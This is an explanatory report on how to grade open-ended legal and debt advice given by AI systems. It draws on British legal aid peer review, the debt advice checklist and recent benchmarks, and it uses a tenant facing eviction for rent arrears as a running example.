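# Grading the quality of open-ended expert advice given by AI systems

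## What it means to grade expert advice

People who are ill, in debt or facing eviction now take their questions to AI systems, which answer in free text, much as a doctor, a debt adviser or a solicitor would. Grading such an answer means judging how good it is as advice, usually without a list of correct answers to mark it against. Auditors of publicly funded legal advice in Britain have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. Researchers who evaluate AI systems started on it later, after relying for years on tests with fixed answers.

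### A tenant asks what to do

Suppose that in June 2026 a tenant in England tells an AI system that she has owed two and a half months' rent since March and that her landlord has sent her a notice. She asks what to do, but does not say who the landlord is or when the notice came.

Either fact could decide whether she keeps her home. A landlord can ask a court to evict a tenant for rent arrears on three grounds, and tenants find ground 8 the hardest to defend against. If the arrears reach a set threshold both on the day the landlord serves notice and on the day of the hearing, the judge must order the eviction, whatever the tenant's circumstances. According to *What the Renters' Rights Act means for rent arrears evictions* (2026), a briefing from the housing charity Shelter, the threshold for a private tenant who pays monthly rose from two months' rent to three on 1 May 2026. The old threshold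 still applied to notices served before that date, and to social tenants, for whom the government had delayed the change until late 2026.

The tenant's debt falls between the two figures. If she has a private landlord who served the notice in May, ground 8 fails, and on the other two grounds the judge can weigh her health, her household and her willingness to pay. If the notice came in April, or if she rents from a housing association, she may well lose her home unless she reduces the debt to less than two months' rent before the hearing.

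An adviser could reasonably answer her in several ways. He could ask for the missing facts before advising at all, or explain both versions of the rule and let her work out which applies. He could start with the money, since a repayment or a benefit claim might bring the debt under the threshold in time. Or he could say little about the law and send her to a free legal adviser that day, as Shelter advises tenants in its guide *Rent arrears and section 8* to look for help as soon as a notice arrives. Two experienced housing solicitors might put these steps in a different order without either being wrong.

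That is why there is no answer key. Reviewers of Scottish legal aid work use a standard instead. The Law Society of Scotland tells them to decide whether advice was appropriate given the circumstances and the information the solicitor had, taking into account ethical, practical and tactical considerations as well as legal ones. An adviser's information depends partly on the questions they ask, so a grader has to judge those too. An answer that is sensible given what the tenant typed may still be poor advice if one more question would have changed it.

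An omission can also do more harm than an error. One reply to the tenant might give the minimum notice period on ground 8 as two weeks, when it is four for a private landlord's notice served in May, so she hurries more than she needs to. Another might contain no false statements but never mention the condition of the property. A grader who looks only for mistakes would prefer the second reply, but a tenant whose landlord has neglected repairs may have a claim for damages, which she can set against the arrears and which can defeat the eviction. The Legal Aid Agency's *Improving Your Quality in Housing* (2026), a guide to faults that reviewers often find in legal aid files in England and Wales, warns that this counterclaim is sometimes the only defence, and that missing it "could lead to the loss of the client's home".

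Longer replies do not solve this problem. An AI system could mention repairs, deposits, benefits and a dozen other topics to every tenant who asks, but the Agency's reviewers treat generic advice, unconnected to the client's circumstances, as a fault in itself. Someone still has to decide how much credit a passing mention deserves.

### Quality, satisfaction and outcome

An evaluator who asks whether the tenant was well served might mean any of three things. Advice quality is how well the advice meets the standard of a competent practitioner, given what the adviser knew or should have found out. Client satisfaction is how the tenant feels about the help she got. Client outcome is what happens to her afterwards, such as whether she keeps the home or clears the debt.

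Satisfaction is a weak guide to quality, because clients can seldom tell whether advice is correct. In its consumer research on legal services, Vanilla Research found that people generally assumed all solicitors were technically competent. After a house purchase or a divorce, they often judged the service by how things had turned out. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared solicitors with non-lawyer advice agencies across 143 organisations, using a client survey, experienced solicitors' grades of case files, and case results. The non-lawyers did better on all three measures, but only slightly better on satisfaction. 76% of their clients rated the service excellent or very good, against 70% of the solicitors' clients, and only 28% of the clients surveyed returned a usable form. The paper concludes that clients' views "tell us very little" about whether the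 advice was correct. Clients can still report things that a file may not show, such as whether the adviser listened.

A tenant can lose her home after good advice or keep it after bad advice, so the outcome is an unreliable test of the advice, even though keeping her home is why she sought it. Suppose a tenant is in arrears only because a benefit payment is late. Under the older version of ground 8, the court could not adjourn the case to wait for the money, even if it was days away. She would lose her home even if her adviser did everything a competent solicitor would do. Now suppose an adviser wrongly tells a tenant that she has no defence and need not bother with one, but the landlord's notice is defective because he copied it from an out-of-date template. In a ground 8 claim the court has no power to overlook a defective notice, so the judge may throw the case out and let her keep her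 home.

Averaging over many cases removes some of this luck if the cases are alike. *Developing outcome measures for the assessment of quality and competence of firms*, a review for the Legal Aid Board in the late 1990s, found that few law firms had enough similar cases for a fair comparison. Almost three-quarters of the firms doing legally aided housing litigation in 1995–96 had five such cases or fewer, and even a firm with 200 would typically have them spread over repossessions, repairs, illegal evictions and several other kinds of dispute. Results are also hard to value. Delay, for example, is bad for most clients but may be what a client in an immigration case wants. An AI system that is asked the same question by thousands of tenants doesn't have this shortage of cases, but the people who run it may never learn what happened to those tenants.

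The same researchers counted satisfaction as one kind of outcome, along with cost and speed. Measuring satisfaction separately is more useful, because a client can be delighted with advice that later leads her to lose her house. Both satisfaction and outcomes can be misleading in a single case, so graders usually judge the advice itself, based on what the adviser could have known at the time. Finding out whether higher grades are associated with better outcomes requires separate evidence.

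### What a score is and what makes it trustworthy

Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same with another grader, on another occasion or with another sample of cases. A driving test is reliable if a learner who passes would also have passed with a different examiner, on a different day and route.

Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A learner driver may get nearly the same mark every time she takes a written quiz on road signs, but the mark is still poor evidence that she can join a motorway. Multiple-choice law questions are similarly weak evidence of an ability to advise tenants. A computer marks them the same way every time, but the questions normally supply the facts that a real tenant leaves out.

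It can be hard to make grades more reliable without making them less valid, and vice versa. Graders will agree fairly easily on whether an answer mentions disrepair. Whether the answer served this particular tenant well is closer to what the evaluator wants to know, but leaves far more room for disagreement. Drawing on their work with legal aid reviewers, Sherr and Paterson (2008) also explain in *Professional Competence* that a long list of exact criteria leaves a reviewer time for fewer files, and that a reviewer who has read too few files cannot reach a valid judgement of the adviser.

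Most graders work from written criteria. A criterion is a single requirement that advice can meet, partly meet or fail. A rubric is a set of criteria, each with points or levels, and a rule for combining them. A small rubric for advice to the tenant might give three points for asking when the notice came, three for asking about disrepair, two for explaining that she need not leave on the day the notice expires, and two for directing her to free legal help. The rule is to add up the points, so an answer that does everything except ask about disrepair earns seven out of ten.

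An overall rating is a single judgement that the grader makes of the whole piece of work, without calculating it from the criteria. A housing solicitor who knows that the tenant's roof has leaked all winter might read the seven-out-of-ten answer and fail it. Reviewers of legal aid files give both kinds of mark. The form they fill in for each housing file, the Legal Aid Agency's *Peer Review Housing Criteria* (2026), has more than twenty questions and a space for an overall mark. They also rate whole firms without using a formula. Under the Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026), good work in some files does not necessarily make up for poor work in others.

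The grader may be a person or a language model. A model grader receives the conversation, usually with the rubric, and returns a verdict on each criterion or on the advice as a whole.

### How two fields came to use expert criteria

For years researchers compared AI systems mainly on questions with one right answer, many of them multiple-choice. For open-ended replies they used public "arenas", where users see two answers and vote for the better one. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) object in *PRBench* that such votes are noisy, subjective and not grounded in expertise. They had 182 legal and financial professionals write realistic questions with a rubric for each, and took their scoring method from HealthBench, an earlier test of health advice. They then tested 20 AI systems three times each against 19,356 criteria. This required more than a million verdicts, too many for the professionals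 to give by hand, so they used a model as the grader.

Legal aid auditing in England and Wales began with administrative checks. The Legal Aid Board, which took over the scheme from the solicitors' professional body in 1989, decided in 1993 to offer contracts to firms that met its standards. One set of standards covered how a firm was managed. Another, the "transaction criteria" that Avrom Sherr, Richard Moorhead and Alan Paterson had drawn up in 1992, listed the information that a competent practitioner's file should contain. Moorhead told The Independent at the time that solicitors should do more than follow the checklist. The checklist was also flawed because every question counted the same, although a vital issue might have one question and a lesser issue five or six. The three researchers later studied peer review, in which experienced practitioners in the same field assess an adviser's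 case files, using agreed criteria and their own professional judgement. (A case file records what the client said, what advice she got and what the adviser did. For an AI system, it is the full conversation and any actions the system took.) In a study published in 2001, they tried peer review alongside client surveys, case results and visits by actors posing as clients. Peer review proved the best method available, according to *Monitoring quality to raise standards of legal practice*, an account of the research by Paterson's own university, Strathclyde. The Board's successor adopted peer review in 2003, and the Legal Aid Agency still runs contract compliance audits alongside it.

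The two fields have moved in nearly opposite directions. Legal aid auditors began with lists and later added a practitioner's overall judgement, which could overrule the total. AI evaluators started with overall judgements from members of the public, then switched to experts' lists. It is still an open question whether AI evaluators should also let an expert overrule the total.

### The decisions an evaluator has to make

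Anyone who grades AI advice has to settle the questions below in order, because they can't write good criteria before choosing the cases, or train graders before writing the criteria.

1. What to borrow from the people who already audit legal and debt advice.
2. Which cases to test with, who plays the client, and how much the client reveals without being asked.
3. Which criteria to write, how to combine them into a score, and what counts as a critical failure, meaning an error or omission serious enough to fail the advice whatever else it does well.
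4. Whether graders should score each answer against the criteria or choose the better of two answers.
5. Which people should grade, how to train them, and how much of the work two of them should mark independently to measure their agreement.
6. Whether a model can do some or all of the grading, and how to check it against human graders.
7. How to find out whether the scores track client outcomes, starting with the evidence on human advisers and going on to tests of AI advice.
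8. What the final grade entitles anyone to claim about the system.

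## How legal and debt advice files are audited

In Britain, legal aid auditors and debt advice auditors assess similar files in very different ways. In England and Wales, an experienced practitioner marks a sample of a firm's legal aid files against a list of questions, then uses professional judgement to rate the firm. In debt advice, an assessor decides whether the adviser met each of about 25 standards, and the score is the percentage met. Evaluators of AI advice can borrow from both methods, but each has faults to avoid.

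### Peer review in England and Wales

The Legal Aid Agency has run more than 6,600 peer reviews of firms since 2005. The reviews cover five areas of law (crime, family, housing, immigration and asylum, and mental health), each with its own panel of reviewers.

Most firms get a review every three to five years. The Agency may act sooner if a contract manager is worried about a firm's work, or if the firm has failed before. It never tells the reviewer which reason applies. A reviewer who knew that a firm was under suspicion would probably find more wrong with it.

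Before assigning anyone, the Agency sends the firm a list of all the reviewers in that area of law. The firm has two weeks to object to any of them and must give a reason, such as that the reviewer has worked there, has a close friend there, or has recently acted against the firm in court. Reviewers do not normally assess firms in their own region unless both sides agree. The Agency then assigns the review at random among the remaining available reviewers, except in a few cases that need a particular specialist.

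A computer picks the files at random from the firm's closed cases, and the firm cannot swap one for another. The reviewer works down the list until they have read 12. The Agency allows up to 14 hours for reading the files and writing the report, which leaves at most a little over an hour per file.

The reviewer fills in a form for every file. The Legal Aid Agency's form for housing cases has three parts, on communication with the client, the advice, and the work that followed. Reviewers answer most questions with a mark from 1 (best) to 5. These questions include "How legally correct was the advice given?", "How tailored was the advice to the client's instructions?" and "How comprehensive was the advice?" A reviewer can answer "not applicable" to any of these three, but not to the questions about taking the client's instructions, identifying the client's problem and gathering further facts,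 so every adviser gets a mark for the questions they asked the client.

Near the end of the form, reviewers must answer yes or no: "Did the adviser or their work in any way prejudice the client?" Prejudice here means damage to the client's position, and a reviewer who answers yes must give details. The equivalent question in the Legal Aid Agency's *Peer Review of Criminal Files* (2026) covers work "not done" as well as work done. Crime reviewers also mark the police investigation, the magistrates' court and the Crown Court separately before they mark the file as a whole. Separate marks can show that a lawyer is good at one stage but poor at another.

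After reading all the files, the reviewer gives the firm one of five ratings. The Legal Aid Agency describes typical signs of each rating but warns that no single sign is necessarily conclusive.

| Rating | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Excellence (1) | Correct and full advice to every client, fitted to their circumstances, with deep knowledge and skilful tactics |
| Competence Plus (2) | Correct and full advice, fitted to the client, from an adviser who takes the initiative |
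| Threshold Competence (3) | Adequate advice that may be brief and may leave out linked problems |
| Below Competence (4) | Inadequate advice, with some cases lacking reasonable skill, care and diligence |
| Failure in Performance (5) | Work substantially below what clients can expect, with at least one major or complete failure |

A firm rated 4 or 5 is in breach of its contract.

The Agency asks reviewers to consider how widespread a firm's poor work is and what caused it, and to bear in mind that every client needs a competent service. Reviewers do not average the file scores to reach the rating, so good files need not balance bad ones. Suppose a firm has ten files that deserve a 2 and two that deserve a 5. The mean is 2.5, which would be a comfortable pass. But if in both bad files the same unsupervised junior adviser failed to notice that a tenant had a defence, a reviewer could fairly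 give the firm a 4, because the next tenant to see that adviser is likely to be let down too. If the two bad files were unrelated slips, the reviewer might still pass the firm.

The reviewer must then justify the rating in a written report, with examples from the files, which should show the firm why it was not rated higher or lower. The report separates major concerns, which can lower a firm's rating to below competence, from those that hardly affect the rating. Major concerns include ignorance of the law and neglecting the needs of a mentally ill client. An untidy file is usually not a major concern unless it is so disorganised that a colleague could not take over the case. Failing to give advice can count as seriously as giving bad advice.

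A firm that gets a 4 or a 5 has 28 days to dispute it, and has to return the files in their original form. The original reviewer goes through the firm's points with a senior colleague, and they uphold or revise the rating. Another expert then checks that they followed the procedure. If the rating stands, a different reviewer usually looks at new files about six months later, again without knowing why. A firm that fails a second time can lose its contract.

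Firms rated 3 or better have no right to dispute the rating. The Agency has a senior reviewer or an independent expert validate 20% of the reports with a rating of 3, to check that the comments support the rating. These validators see the report but not the files, so they would not notice if a reviewer had misread a file. Reports with a rating of 1 or 2 go to the firm without validation.

As a result, ratings that are too harsh get much more scrutiny than ratings that are too generous. A firm has every reason to contest an unfair 4 but no reason to mention an undeserved 2. The main protection against generous ratings is that the independent expert compares each reviewer's range of ratings with the rest of the panel's. If a reviewer's range is unusual, the expert can look into that reviewer's earlier ratings and, if doubts remain, ask for a separate review. This should expose a reviewer who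 is habitually lenient, but probably not one who is briefly careless.

### Scotland's three marks and a "cannot assess"

Scottish reviewers also rely on judgement, but they have more explicit rules of thumb. Under the Scottish Legal Aid Board's *Guidelines on the Application of the Criminal Quality Assurance Scheme* (2023), a reviewer gives each criterion a 1 if the work falls below requirements, a 2 if it meets them and a 3 if it exceeds them. The scale runs the opposite way from the one in England and Wales, where 1 is the best score.

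If a criterion is irrelevant to the case, the reviewer marks it "not applicable". If the file has too little information to judge, the reviewer enters a C, for "cannot assess". A file with three 1s, or with three Cs, is likely to fail. The Board sets no threshold for a mixture of 1s and Cs, and tells reviewers not to add up the marks rigidly. In exceptional cases, one serious failing, such as a missed court date, is enough to fail a file, and a reviewer who finds negligence must fail it.

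The reviewer then gives the file an overall mark from 1 to 5, where 3 is a pass. A solicitor normally has to pass on six files out of eight. Reviewers can depart from this rule, for example when the failures are marginal and the passes strong, but they have to give reasons. They may also receive the findings of the solicitor's previous review, which they should read only after marking the new files. A committee makes the final decision. The Scottish Legal Aid Board also has a separate scheme for children's cases, with 19 criteria, in which the committee can change a reviewer's mark if it explains the change to the firm.

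Under the criminal guidelines, a reviewer who would have run the case differently should leave the solicitor's choice alone unless "no reasonable solicitor" would have made it. The test comes from *Hunter v Hanley*, a 1955 negligence case, and the Law Society of Scotland has its civil reviewers use it to decide whether advice was accurate. It works well for separating acceptable from unacceptable advice, but it is less useful for deciding which of two competent advisers is better, as buyers of AI systems will often want to do.

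The Scottish Legal Aid Board also allows reviewers to consider the outcome of the case, which is in tension with its instruction to put themselves in the solicitor's position at the time.

### The debt advice checklist

The Money and Pensions Service, a public body, is the largest funder of free debt advice in England. It pays other organisations to give the advice, and until March 2022 it assessed their work through a peer assessment scheme. *Findings and Recommendations from a Review into the appropriateness of the Standards* (2024), by the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, describes the checks that followed. A 2018 Act required the Service to set standards for the advice it funds and to monitor whether advisers meet them. The Authority approved the standards in January 2021, but the Service's existing quality checks did not directly measure compliance, so the Service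 designed a checklist that did. The Service tested the checklist with advice organisations from April 2022 and started formal monitoring in February 2023, when new contracts made the standards binding.

Each month, an advice organisation picks and scores some of the cases it completed the month before. The minimum is 10 to 20 cases, depending on the organisation's size. It sends the case files and any recordings to an independent assessor, who scores the same cases without seeing the organisation's marks. The Service holds meetings to resolve recurring differences, and an organisation that still disagrees can appeal. Between February and September 2023, organisations appealed against 474 of 24,260 verdicts. By the time of the Authority's review, the Service had decided 375 of these appeals, upholding 58 in full and 12 in part.

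The Money and Pensions Service's *Quality Assurance Customer Facing Assessment Guidance* (2024) has assessors check an ordinary debt case against 25 standards. Some are central to the advice, such as the requirements that it be "impartial and accurate" and that the adviser look for anything urgent, such as a court date. Others are more procedural, such as telling the client about the digital tools on the Service's website. Assessors choose from four verdicts for each standard, and can also mark a few standards "not applicable". The examples here are invented.

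| Verdict | What the assessor finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Evidence that the adviser did everything the standard requires | The adviser asks about court dates and plans around them |
| Not met, no impact | The standard is not met, but there is no sign that this affected the client | The adviser never mentions a budgeting tool, but draws up the budget himself |
| Not met, with impact | The client was affected, but there is no sign of financial loss or harm | The adviser leaves out a debt, and the client has to come back and start again |
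| Not met, with detriment | The client suffered actual financial loss or harm | The adviser misses a deadline, and the client has to pay court costs |

A case's score is the percentage of applicable standards that the adviser met. Each month, the Service averages an organisation's case scores and compares the average with a target. The target started at 80%, rose to 83% in February 2024, and was due to reach 85% a year later.

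The verdicts record how much harm a failure did, but the harm does not affect the score. An adviser fails one standard out of 25 whether they cost the client money or forgot to mention a website. If bad advice breaches only the accuracy standard, the case still scores 96%.

Some of the standards are also hard to fail. Four prohibit things like selling the client a financial product or taking an improper payment. Another requires advisers to point clients towards further help, and assessors count it as met if the client did not need any. These five standards make up a fifth of the checklist, and an adviser who said almost nothing could meet most of them.

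### What the regulator said about the checklist

The law requires the Financial Conduct Authority to review the standards and their monitoring at least every three years. Its first review, covering 2021 to 2023, looked at how the Service checks advice but did not grade the advice itself.

The Authority found that the standards suited the Service's purpose but were hard to score. The Service had written them as broad principles before anyone designed the checklist. One standard requires advisers to ask about the client's financial and personal circumstances, which can mean a dozen or more separate facts. Missing even one minor fact meant failing the whole standard, and advisers failed it in 64% of cases. Another standard requires advice to be both timely and relevant, so readers cannot tell from a fail which was missing. Two standards about the client's next steps overlapped so much that one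 omission could make an adviser fail both. Organisations appealed against these two most often, 93 and 74 times.

The Authority had more serious doubts about what the scores proved. The organisations chose which of their own cases to submit, so they could pick the good ones. The sample covered less than 1% of completed debt cases and left out clients who had given up partway through, perhaps because the advice was poor.

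In 977 debt cases from February to September 2023, the independent assessor found two in which the client had suffered financial loss or harm. The Authority thought this was low, and suspected it was partly due to self-selection and to the Service's definition of detriment, which covered only actual financial harm or loss. A client who stayed in debt longer than necessary, or whose health suffered, might not count. Future losses would not count either, and assessors saw most cases soon after they ended. For example, if an adviser recommends a repayment plan that the client cannot keep up for more than a year, the client will not yet have missed a payment when the assessor reads the file a few weeks later.

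The Authority made 22 recommendations, including that the Service choose cases at random or target them itself, give more weight to the most important standards, widen the definition of detriment, and record missing evidence separately. The Service agreed that some failures were more likely than others to harm clients, and proposed to consider weighting when it reviewed the standards. It also accepted that its definition of detriment could be broader, but argued that the "with impact" verdict already captured some of the other harms. On following clients for longer, it replied that its funding usually ends when the advice does, and that it relies on surveys after that.

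The Money and Pensions Service issued a new version of its assessor guidance in March 2024, two months after the Authority finished its review and shortly before the report came out. Under the new version, only financial loss or harm still counted as detriment, and assessors still had to mark a standard "not met" if the evidence was insufficient. The Authority's next statutory review is due by January 2027.

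### The same mistake under each scheme

The tenant from the earlier example, who owes two and a half months' rent, might see an adviser who is courteous, draws up a careful budget, explains how he will use her data and refers her to a support group. But he also tells her that the judge does not have to evict her, because she owes less than three months' rent. He has not asked when the notice came. It came in April, so the old two-month threshold applies and she may well lose her home.

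An assessor using the debt checklist might fail the adviser on four standards: asking for relevant information, accuracy, timeliness and relevance, and explaining the tenant's options. The case would then score 21 out of 25, or 84%, which would have beaten the target in 2023 and 2024 but would miss the 85% planned for 2025 by one percentage point. If the assessor reads the file before the hearing, they would probably record the harm as "impact", because the tenant has not yet lost anything.

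A legal aid reviewer could give the adviser the same good marks for his manner and his budget, but would also have to answer yes to the question about prejudice and could fail the file for that alone. A reviewer in Scotland could do the same. Peer review clearly works better in this case, because a score of 84% overstates how well the tenant was advised.

The checklist has advantages when the aim is to improve a service, because it produces figures that a reviewer cannot get by reading 12 files and forming a view of the firm. In July 2023 one debt advice organisation's score fell below 80%. The Service worked with it on telephone scripts, case recording and fact sheets, and the score recovered by September. The Financial Conduct Authority could also compare ways of delivering advice, and found that advisers failed the standard on asking for information in 68% of face-to-face cases, 62% of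 telephone cases and 61% of digital ones.

A checklist score is also easier to challenge, because an organisation can see exactly where it lost marks and appeal against each one. A law firm that gets a 4 can dispute the reviewer's reasons, but it can't recalculate the rating, because there is no formula. The Legal Aid Agency answers that a rating should reflect the shared view of the whole panel, not one reviewer's taste. This is persuasive only if reviewers agree with one another, which the Agency can find out only by having several of them mark the same files.

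### What the file leaves out

All these auditors depend on written records. The Legal Aid Agency warns housing advisers that if the file has no record of full instructions, the client may not have been asked the right questions. The Scottish Legal Aid Board tells reviewers that evidence in a file note they cannot read is not available to them. Debt assessors mark the standard "not met" when evidence is unavailable.

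Because auditors work from the file, an adviser who gives excellent advice by telephone but makes no note of it may fail, while one who muddles a client in person and then sends a tidy letter may pass. Penalising poor records is reasonable, because the client needs something to refer back to and a colleague may have to take over the case, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The Financial Conduct Authority pointed out that the Money and Pensions Service could not tell from a "not met" whether an organisation had bad advisers or bad note-takers. Scotland's C mark separates poor records from poor advice, although three C marks are likely to fail the file. Debt assessors can partly avoid the problem when the organisation sends a call recording or webchat transcript.

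Even a perfect recording would leave out facts that never came up. If nobody asked a tenant about repairs, her file looks the same whether her flat is in good condition or has a leaking roof. The Legal Aid Agency says that failing to ask may amount to negligence, so a reviewer can mark the adviser down for it, but the reviewer cannot know whether this tenant lost a defence.

### What carries over to AI transcripts

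A transcript of a conversation with an AI system largely solves the problem of poor notes. If the notice period is not in the transcript, graders can conclude that the system did not mention it. They can also drop criteria about record-keeping. They should keep a "cannot assess" mark for the few things a transcript may not show, such as a document the tenant uploaded, something the system remembered from an earlier conversation, or an email it sent for her. They also need to judge whether she could find the important advice among everything else on the screen.

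Like a paper file, the transcript doesn't show problems that nobody mentioned, such as a leaking roof. Evaluators can get round this by using simulated clients, whose circumstances they know because they made them up.

Evaluators of AI systems could easily adopt several of the legal aid safeguards. Graders need not know which system wrote an answer, or that anyone has doubts about it. They should not work for the system's developer or a competitor. They can mark the new version of a system before looking at how the old one did, as Scottish reviewers do with solicitors. They can also answer the question about prejudice separately from the other criteria, and give reasons that a developer could check against the transcript.

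Graders also need to apply the law as it stood on the day of the conversation. The Legal Aid Agency changed its forms in August 2026, and its *Updated Peer Review Quality Guides and Criteria Sheets* (2026) explains that a reviewer may have to complete two different forms in one review so that the standard matches the date of the work. Without a similar rule, a grader working in June could mark an AI system wrong for correctly telling a private tenant in April that the threshold was two months' rent.

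The rule that good files do not necessarily make up for bad ones matters at least as much for AI. If a system regularly gives housing association tenants the threshold for private tenants, a high average score across other users does not help them. The same model may be answering thousands of people, so a mistake in two transcripts out of twelve could be affecting many of them. Graders should therefore look for what the failures have in common before deciding on an overall rating. They are less able than legal aid reviewers to identify the cause, because a transcript gives few clues about what went wrong in a model's training, whereas an experienced solicitor can recognise the signs of an unsupervised trainee.

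AI evaluators could improve on the Agency's checks by re-examining high grades as often as low ones, because developers, like law firms, are unlikely to complain that a grade is too high.

Evaluators of AI advice should also avoid the debt scheme's practice of reviewing only completed cases. A conversation with an AI system often has no clear end. The tenant may stop typing because she has what she needs or because she has given up, and an evaluator who discards unfinished conversations will miss the ones where people gave up.

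## Choosing the cases and clients to test with

Evaluators need to assemble a set of test cases because they can rarely grade everything an AI system has told its users, and before launch there are no user conversations to grade. The grade will hold only for advice on cases like those in the set. The cases can come from real conversations, questions that experts write, or simulated clients played by people or language models.

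### Four sources of cases

Real conversations show what people ask, in their own words, and where they give up. They leave out everyone who does not use the system, and any fact that never came up. They are also hard to reuse. A tenant's recorded reply about when her notice came won't fit if the new version of the system asks who her landlord is, so only her first message can be reused. Privacy is a bigger problem here than with the other sources. A tenant who asks about her arrears hasn't agreed to let a panel of graders read about them, and her messages may describe her children too. The evaluator should get her consent and also remove identifying details. Even then the sample will be skewed, because people with the most to hide are probably the least likely to agree.

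Practitioners can write questions about traps that are too rare to turn up in a small batch of real conversations. But they know only about the people who reached them, and they tend to include the facts that matter because they know which ones do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, gave 16 undergraduates two minutes to read about a civil case, took the papers away, and had them write to a legal assistant as the claimant. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the eight others 68.1%, in messages of similar length. The groups were tiny, but an experienced solicitor would probably leave out less than a law student. A practitioner who borrows from a real case also owes that client confidentiality, and changing the client's name isn't enough if a neighbour would recognise the story.

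A trained actor playing a client can withhold facts, misunderstand an answer and ask again. But the actor doesn't feel a real client's fears, such as losing a home, and the work is slow, so there will be few cases. Using an invented story avoids exposing a real client, though human advisers have to consent to covert visits.

A language model can play the same client hundreds of times for little money. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 25 legal experts turn 461 published court cases from China and the United States into clients, each with four different manners. Because all of these disputes had reached a court, the cases leave out people who settled, gave up or never knew they had a claim. The people named in the judgments also did not volunteer to have their cases used for testing. For *LexPilot*, which also uses court judgments, Zhang and colleagues masked identity numbers,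 disguised names and published case numbers instead of the judgments. A model may also be more patient and articulate than a real client, and we need separate evidence on whether results with simulated users predict results with real ones.

Most evaluators will need to combine methods. The first messages that real users send are the best guide to which problems people bring and how they word them. Experts can use them to write the cases. Models can then play most of the clients, and people can play a smaller number as a check.

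### Why a complete question tests too little

If a test question supplies the date of the tenant's notice and the type of landlord, graders can't tell whether the system would have asked for them. AI systems often fail to ask. When Zhang and colleagues gave three systems incomplete legal questions, only 4% to 7% of the replies told the user that something important was missing, and between 34% and 41% went straight to a verdict.

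The *LexPilot* test uses 432 Chinese civil judgments. Each judgment has two versions of a consultation, one with the facts that decided the dispute and one without. The AI system predicts whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score is a form of kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance. A score of 1 means the system always matched the court, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

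Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten systems, scored 0.65 on the complete versions. It scored 0.43 on the incomplete ones when it answered at once, and 0.52 when it could first question a simulated client for up to three rounds. The ranking also changed, with MiniMax-M3 falling from fifth on the complete versions to a tie for seventh when it had to ask for the facts. Its questions did not improve its score. Predicting a verdict is a narrower task than advising someone, but a test made up of complete questions would have made all ten systems look better than they are.

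Some cases should include all the information needed to give advice, or the test will reward a system that asks every client for more. Claude Opus 5 recognised 84% of the incomplete consultations as incomplete, but treated only 61% of the complete ones as ready to answer.

### The model clients of the legal aid pilot

Evaluators can copy most of their procedure from the legal aid pilot of 1997 to 1999, described in *Contesting Professionalism*. The researchers sent anonymous "model clients" to 45 solicitors' firms and advice agencies, chosen mainly at random from each of the pilot's payment groups. They left out places that were hard to reach by public transport, because a client might make three visits in a day.

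They recruited four clients from acting and market research. Each candidate had an interview and a practical test, in which they took part in a mock advice session and recorded what happened. In training, the clients learned not to steer the conversation and to report as accurately as possible how the adviser treated them and what advice they got. They also rehearsed the approaches an adviser might take.

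The researchers wrote detailed scenarios on debt, employment, housing and personal injury, with local details for each area. They avoided welfare benefits and immigration because an adviser might call the benefits office or the Home Office and find out that the client did not exist. An AI system that can send emails or submit forms raises the same problem, since it could send an invented complaint to a real landlord. Evaluators should give such a system dummy addresses and copies of any websites it needs.

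After each visit, the client reported on the waiting time, the staff, the adviser's attitude and apparent competence, and the advice itself. Peer reviewers, not the client, then judged whether the advice was right, using the client's report and any letters the adviser sent afterwards.

The advisers had agreed in their contracts that a model client might visit, but they did not know when the visit would happen or who the client would be. Their work for the model client counted towards the contract. The researchers did not give the Legal Aid Board any information from the visits that identified an adviser or an organisation.

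When an AI system gives the advice, evaluators can read the transcript instead of relying on the client's memory. A human client can still report whether she understood the advice. Barton, Cunningham and colleagues (2006), in *Valuing What Clients Think*, trained lay people to play clients for more than 250 law students in Glasgow. They argue that the client can judge whether she understood better than a lawyer watching a video, who may not notice words with a special legal meaning. They also warn that someone who plays the part repeatedly starts to understand things a real client would not, so evaluators should keep bringing in new people.

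### Writing a brief that holds facts back

The Glasgow method comes from medical schools, where "standardized patients" learn to answer the same question in the same way every time. For each legal scenario, the law teachers listed the facts that a student needed to ask for. Afterwards the client ticked yes or no for each one. An evaluator can build a brief for the tenant along the same lines:

| Part of the brief | What it contains |
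|---|---|
| Opening message | She owes two and a half months' rent, her landlord has sent a notice, and she wants to know what to do |
| Facts she gives only if asked | The landlord is private; the notice came on 20 April; the roof has leaked since November and she has told him so by text |
| A mistaken belief | She thinks she must leave on the day the notice runs out |
| Something she does not know | Whether the landlord used the right form |
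| Manner | Polite, brief and embarrassed about the debt |
| When she stops | When she knows what to do next, or after ten messages |

The client answers only the question she is asked. "Has the landlord neglected any repairs?" and "Is the flat in decent condition?" should both lead her to mention the leak. "Do you have a defence?" should not, because she doesn't know that a leak might be one.

A hidden fact must also be one that a competent adviser would think to ask about, or the result will depend on luck. In *DLawBench*, Zhang and colleagues had a second legal expert check that the adviser could discover or infer the truth behind each disputed belief from the undisputed facts.

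Before using a model as the client, the evaluator should test the client. One that volunteers the leak makes the AI system look better at asking questions than it is, and one that stonewalls makes it look worse. For *LexPilot*, Zhang and colleagues tried four probes on their simulated client in each of 72 cases:

- A direct question about a hidden fact got a correct and sufficient answer 94% of the time.
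- An everyday or roundabout question about the same fact got one 92% of the time.
- A broad question that only mentioned the legal issue should not have revealed the fact. The client gave away too much in 6% of cases.
- When the experimenters deleted the fact from the brief and asked the direct question again, the client properly admitted that it did not know 93% of the time.

An evaluator could run these checks in a day or two, and should repeat them whenever the model playing the client changes.

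### How many cases

For a first review, the Legal Aid Agency draws 15 files at random. The reviewer reads 12, and the other three are spares in case some are unusable. The Agency commissioned research from Ministry of Justice statisticians and states that 12 files give at least 97.5% confidence that the rating accurately reflects the firm's overall quality. That may well be true of a rating that depends on patterns across the files, but 12 files could still miss a rare, dangerous mistake.

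If a proportion *p* of all cases are bad, the chance that *n* random cases include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a quarter of a firm's files are poor, the chance that 12 random files include no poor ones is 0.75¹², or about 3%. If 5% are dangerous, the chance that 12 random files include no dangerous ones is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

| Share of cases that are bad | Chance that 12 cases miss them all | 40 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases |
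|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
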